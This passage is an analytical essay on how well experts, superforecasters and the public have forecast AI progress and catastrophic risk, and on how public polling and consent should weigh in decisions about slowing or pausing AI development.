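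On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the year by which each group gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The people and questions differ from those in the 2022 tournament, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, watching AI improve for nine months seems to have brought the groups closer together than arguing for four months did.

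People often misquote the panel's figures. The median expert gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, but only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the date for an even chance is later, probably between 2050 and 2065. The panel also used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI has to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

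The institute had to correct another figure, 23% for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match in 2030, but had reported the answer as the scenario's probability. An expert could answer 23% and still give the scenario no chance, if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it and be wrong.

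### Forecasts and outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
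| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each of these four outcomes two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. All four depended on whether language models would improve quickly, so they are closer to a single test than to four independent ones. A person who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent.

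Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology rather than insight into AI.

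The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". This gives some support to treating a trend as the default forecast, although the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

Later forecasts were wrong in the same way. Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he also reported his own wrong predictions.

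| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters' for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers' in December 2024 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
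| Most forecasters' for the whole economy | No large effect on output or employment yet | No large effect yet |

LEAP has had the same trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after the panel's fourth survey closed, AI reached the level on a coding benchmark that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. In April 2026, when the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success, the median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

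The experts' prediction implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the rate METR had measured from 2019. If they had used METR's rate from 2023, they would have predicted nearly six hours. The comparison is rough because METR calculated both rates for 50% success. Todd gives a similar explanation for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends.

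Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Others got the pace about right. The AI Digest ran a survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, that asked people to forecast 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. They were forecasting only one year ahead, which is much easier than the three years the tournament asked for.

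Repeated surprises in the same direction are evidence that a forecast is biased. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that AI kept surprising her with its speed "no matter how often I update my predictions". A forecaster who can predict that she will soon have to raise her estimate should raise it now. Anyone who uses the experts' median forecast for benchmarks without adjusting it upwards therefore has to justify that choice.

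### What a bad benchmark forecast discredits

The institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate. The data therefore don't support distrusting people's forecasts of AI catastrophe because they gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance.

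How much the error matters depends on why someone's estimate was low. Suppose a sceptic put the risk of extinction at 0.4% because she saw a 40% chance of very capable AI this century and a 1% chance that such an AI would kill everyone. If the benchmarks convince her that very capable AI is certain, her estimate rises to only 1%. Raising it to the experts' 3% would take a different kind of evidence, about whether people could control such an AI. If her estimate had been 0.4% because she thought very capable AI was almost impossible, the same benchmarks could multiply it many times over.

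Economic forecasts are harder to interpret, because most forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue but correctly expected little effect on the whole economy. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags behind ability. But some of these forecasters may have been right about the economy by luck. Anyone who predicted little effect because they expected weak models was wrong about the models, and might have predicted a much larger effect if they had known how good the models would be.

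Conditional questions can separate the two beliefs. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters imagined that AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, then estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. A sceptic who thinks the premise unlikely still has to say what would follow from it. If the premise comes true, others can check that forecast separately from the sceptic's doubt about the premise.

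AI systems may soon supply such estimates. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well these systems handle conditional ones. A decision about a pause depends on conditional forecasts because governments need to know what would happen with and without one.

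### Who counts as an expert

Surveys of "AI experts" usually ask whoever has published in the field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecasts are now dated, but they show how unreliable a single answer can be. The researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but when asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The change in wording moved the same group's forecast by 69 years.

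Publishing papers on AI is good preparation for some questions and not for others:

| Question | Who has relevant experience | Why the group may be biased |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI's abilities grow? | Researchers at leading AI companies | Many hold shares, and many joined because they expected AI to matter |
| How fast will firms and people adopt it? | Economists and managers | Their experience comes from slower technologies |
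| Could it cause a catastrophe? | Researchers in AI safety and security | Many entered the field because they were worried |
| Would a pause hold? | Specialists in arms control and foreign policy | Few have worked on AI |

Agreement among people who study AI safety is weak evidence that their worries are justified, because people who found the arguments unconvincing mostly went to work on something else. The group could still be right despite this shared bias. Its members may have become worried because they looked at good arguments early.

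Employment can bias people in either direction. Staff who own shares gain if investors believe in rapid progress, and they lose if governments stop it. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could slow their own companies, so simple self-interest doesn't explain their request well. University researchers have interests too, for example if large language models have made their own methods obsolete.

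### Who answers

People who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. If 30% of researchers are very worried about AI and worried people are twice as likely to answer, they will make up 46% of the replies. The effect can be large when people choose to attend a talk on the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event gave a median probability of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment beforehand, ten times the median among the surveyed researchers. Some of that gap comes from differences in wording and the two years between the surveys.

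Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to respond to their survey, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The check helps, but it can't show whether the people who didn't respond held different opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined because many questions took the perspective of people who fear extinction. If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstated how worried AI researchers are.

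O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid leading questions. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. They believe this is the largest survey of AI researchers. They asked what one thing about AI worried people most. Only 3% named existential risks, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control. When asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

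O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. The 3% figure doesn't establish that, because someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Their survey measures which concerns are foremost in people's minds, while Grace and colleagues' measures the probability people give when asked, so the two results are compatible. The newer survey is also subject to selection. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the questionnaire, but the replies analysed come from about 4% of those invited.

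Views may also have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour this out of concern about jobs or misinformation, without expecting rapid progress or extinction.

Different definitions can make experts seem to disagree more than they do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, as a catastrophe, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. This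 difference makes the study's estimates sound far more alarming than the tournament's 12% by 2100.

Even with the lower bar, the Delphi figures are hard to accept as they stand. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Either the experts thought the risks overlapped heavily, or they overestimated many of them because they considered each one separately.

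### What follows from the disagreement

Some people argue that governments should wait until the experts agree, which makes sense if time will settle the question. Waiting has helped with the pace of progress, because the superforecasters raised their estimates as results came in. But it probably won't soon settle the disagreement about catastrophe, since the participants in the 2023 study expected even one of their best cruxes to close only a twentieth of the gap between them by 2030. A government that waits for agreement about catastrophe may never act, so a rule that it must wait needs the same justification as a decision not to act.

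Others treat disagreement as a reason for caution. They are right when the disagreement reveals a serious risk that a government had ignored. If every expert had put the risk at 1% and half now put it at 50%, the plain average rises from 1% to about 25%. But disagreement doesn't raise the estimate on its own. If every expert had said 30% and they now split evenly between 5% and 55%, the plain average is still 30% and the geometric mean of odds falls to 20%. Caution also doesn't automatically favor a pause, because some of these experts worry about what a pause would do.

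The third response is to ignore the experts. A government could do this for short-term questions about benchmarks without losing much, because a simple trend line did as well as a typical expert. It could not replace them with ordinary intuition, because educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the tournament's near-term questions, which would put them around the third percentile. No trend line exists for catastrophes, so anyone who ignores the experts still relies on an unstated and unexamined forecast.

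Experts who disagree about forecasts can also agree about what to do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that foreign policy specialists disagreed about almost everything in July 2026, but agreed that no one was ready to govern the AI that was coming. In the 2022 tournament, even the sceptical superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%. Few people would call that too small to prepare for, but by the thresholds worked out earlier it is far too small to justify a pause, unless the loss is much larger than those examples assumed.

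## What weight the public's view should have

AI experts can't decide for everyone else how bad a catastrophe would be or how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one. Most of the people who would bear the risk are not experts, and in the United States most of them tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Their opinion could be evidence about the pace of AI progress. It could also be a refusal of consent, which counts because they would bear the risk, regardless of how much they know about the pace.

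A person's refusal to accept a risk can count even when their opinion is nearly worthless as evidence of how large the risk is. For example, a patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can't judge well how dangerous they are, but a surgeon may not operate if the patient refuses.

### What people mean by "too fast"

"Too fast" combines a belief about speed with a judgement about how much speed is acceptable. A driver and a passenger can agree that the car is doing 70 and disagree about whether that is too fast.

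The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*) and a YouGov poll with The Economist (YouGov, 2026) got similar results that year.

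| Poll | Month in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | May | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | About 25% | 8% | Not reported |

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults by telephone how the speed of AI development compared with their expectations, but not whether that speed was acceptable. Of these, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. A month earlier, Pew had found that 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly". If both figures are right, at least 12% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly but no faster than they had expected.

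The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides stronger evidence that people who call AI progress "too fast" are mainly judging what pace is acceptable. Members of the public on the panel expected slower progress on software tasks than the experts did, yet most Americans still consider the pace too fast.

### Public opinion as evidence of the pace

Public concern about AI does not seem to track the pace of AI progress. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since, though even METR's slowest estimate implies that time horizons grew more than fortyfold in that period.

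Concern about AI also differs by political group and by country. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which fear tended to be highest in wealthy countries with many daily users. Models improve at the same rate wherever people live and however they vote, so these differences must come from something else, such as politics, trust or what people stand to lose.

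People are much better judges of how AI affects their own lives than of how fast it is progressing. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 21% said AI affected their daily lives a lot and 17% said it didn't affect them at all, and these figures had hardly changed in a year. This is modest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags behind ability, but it isn't evidence of what the best models can do.

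### How wording changes the answer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that used random samples. He left out polls that anyone can join, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did.

Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but by very different margins. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited, a ratio of almost six to one, while 37% chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good.

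The most alarming result comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but they need not think the risk is large, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it.

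Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives that pollsters offer:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place (2025) | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Support an immediate pause until safety is proven (2025) | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Pick one of four options for AI companies (September 2026) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
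| Speed up, slow down or keep about the same pace (2023) | 11% speed up, 33% slow down, 39% same pace |
| Agree with a message for slowing down or one against it (2023) | 56% for, 35% against |

The 67% comes from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults. Verasight began the question by telling respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause. The second result comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause. The third comes from Quinnipiac's September poll. AI Impacts, a research group, collected the two results from 2023.

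Support for stopping was less than half as high in Quinnipiac's poll, which also let people choose slowing down. If opinion was the same during both polls, nearly four-fifths of those who chose slowing down would have to accept a pause for the total to reach 67%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for safety rules changes much less with the wording, even when the question mentions a drawback. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% told Gallup they would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred maximum speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that offered a choice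 between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, though "careful" is a favourable description.

None of these questions specified how much people would have to give up. A person who accepts "slower" might be thinking of a few months, and might answer differently if the delay were ten years or held up a cure for a parent's illness. These polls are therefore good evidence that Americans want safety rules and some slowing, but not that they want a pause.

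### Where experts and the public differ most

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two 2024 surveys that put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and to AI experts, whom Pew found through AI conferences. The widest of the main gaps was over personal benefit, which 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected from AI. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. More than half of the public, but only 15% of experts, were more concerned than excited about AI.

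Experts and the public differ on how much AI will benefit them personally, but both could be right about themselves, since AI experts earn their living from AI. They do disagree about the country's future. The experts' greater knowledge could explain that disagreement, but so could the fact that people who expect a technology to do good are more likely to make a career of it. Both groups wanted more control over AI in their own lives and thought government regulation might not go far enough.

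Ignorance doesn't fully explain public concern either. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group contained only about 200 people, who rated their own knowledge, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if people were concerned mainly because they didn't understand AI.

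### How a layperson can choose between experts

Voters who want to follow the experts have to decide which experts to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree about a subject she can't judge herself.

A layperson who may not be able to follow the technical evidence can still listen to the experts' arguments and notice whether one answers the other's objections and gets no answer back. In the dispute over the AI 2027 model, anyone could see that titotal made specific criticisms and that Lifland answered them and conceded several. This is a good reason to take both of them seriously, but it doesn't show when a superhuman coder will arrive. An expert may also do better in such an exchange because they are better at debating.

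A novice can ask how many other experts agree. Goldman warned that numbers alone prove little. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, the agreement of a thousand of them is no more evidence than his word alone, because they would have agreed even if he was wrong. AI researchers' opinions aren't independent either, though the researchers are not blind followers. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from groups that started far apart. On the near-term pace of AI, superforecasters have moved towards the experts and on some questions past them, so a novice can put some trust in what both groups now expect. The two groups have shown no comparable agreement about catastrophe.

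Credentials are the least useful test here. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. Credentials can help a novice ignore people who know nothing about AI, but not choose among these three.

Americans already seem to judge people in this debate by their interests, since 74% told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust of executives doesn't favour either side, because the executives who opposed a slowdown also had money at stake. This test works better on people who speak against their own interests, such as employees with company shares who ask for ways to slow their employers down.

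Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence of which experts to believe. Predicting an eclipse takes astronomy, but on the day anyone can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a novice could not have judged in 2022 whether AI would soon reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but she can now see that it did, and that AI experts had thought this more likely than superforecasters had. But forecasters' accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so track records help her decide whom to believe about next year's models but not about extinction.

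### Refusing a risk without proving that it is large

Voters who can't tell which experts are right about catastrophe might still have the right to refuse the risk, as patients do in medicine. A patient can refuse an operation without proving that it is dangerous, even if the surgeon has proved that it is safe. Applied to AI, this rule is stricter than Yampolskiy's demand for proof of safety, because a developer who had the proof would still need the public's permission. The Statement on Superintelligence comes close to this rule by requiring strong public support as well as scientific consensus.

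Medical consent also treats agreement and refusal differently. If a doctor hides the dangers of an operation, the patient's agreement is invalid, but a patient may refuse an operation without reading anything about it. By the same reasoning, when AI companies withhold evidence, nobody can claim that the public has knowingly accepted the risk, but the public's refusal is still valid.

People commonly care about more than the size of a risk. The American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater when they choose them, as in skiing, than when others impose them. Someone who drives to work every day can therefore object to a much smaller risk from AI without being inconsistent.

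A patient who refuses treatment decides only for herself, whereas stopping AI would stop it for everybody. Giving each person a veto would prevent almost anything. If 500 people each have an independent 99% chance of agreeing to something, the chance that they all agree is less than 1%. Pedestrians never individually agreed to the danger from cars, but societies let people drive because elected governments set the rules. Consent to a shared risk has to work similarly. An opinion poll is a weak substitute for a vote or a law because people answer in seconds and don't have to live with the result.

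A pause would also affect people who never agreed to it, such as patients hoping for a cure. Supporters of a right to refuse can reply that withholding a possible benefit is different from imposing a new danger. Bostrom's calculation counts a death from delay the same as a death from AI, so anyone who accepts this distinction will give his figures less weight. An American majority also cannot refuse AI on behalf of people in Asia who are keen on it, or accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Europeans.

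### The case against deciding technical questions by majority

Whether the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss is a measurement artefact doesn't depend on how many people think so. More than half of the people in Quinnipiac's March poll said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. Majorities have also disagreed with scientists about other technologies. In Pew's 2014 surveys, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public considered genetically modified food safe to eat. A government that followed the public would have deprived farmers and shoppers of a useful technology over a danger that most scientists did not see.

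This is a strong argument against using polls as evidence about technical facts, but a much weaker one against the public's refusal to accept a risk, because knowing how a neural network works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should accept. Experts who expect to benefit personally are also poorly placed to make that decision for people who don't.

### Experts estimate, the public decides

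In a common compromise, experts estimate the risk and the public, through its representatives, decides how much risk is acceptable. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended a similar separation between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. In the threshold rule, experts would supply the probability *p*, and the public would say how bad each mistake would be.

Americans seem to want something like this. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, they thought international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations should have the most say over advanced AI, ahead of the companies building it. But Pew found in February that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, which means many people would be delegating the decision to a body they don't trust.

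The compromise is easy to apply when experts agree on the estimate, but harder when they don't. For industrial dangers, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should have to tolerate, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600 a year, so the first is within the limit for the public and the second exceeds it.

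| Highest yearly risk the public accepts | On the superforecasters' estimate | On the AI experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 | Acceptable | Too high |
| 1 in a million | Too high | Too high |

The experts' disagreement changes the decision only if the public's limit on risk falls between their estimates. If the public insists on a limit of 1 in a million, it doesn't need to know which group is right. These limits are only a rough guide for AI. The yearly risk probably won't be constant, people may want a stricter limit for an event that kills everyone at once, and a fixed limit leaves out what they would lose by stopping.

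A limit of 1 in 10,000 leaves the compromise incomplete, because somebody has to decide what to do when one group of experts finds the risk acceptable and the other doesn't. The burden of proof falls on those who want to stop if a government acts only when both groups find the risk too high, and on developers if one group is enough. The average of the two estimates is also above the limit, whether it is the plain average or the geometric mean of odds.

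The compromise leaves decisions about which mistake to risk to the public, so the public should also choose between these rules. A one-line poll question is a poor way to ask them. A University of Maryland (2025) questionnaire is closer to what is needed, because it explains AI's potential benefits and people's fears about it before asking about ways to regulate it. Legislators would do best to settle the rule before experts produce their next estimates, while neither side knows which rule will favour it.
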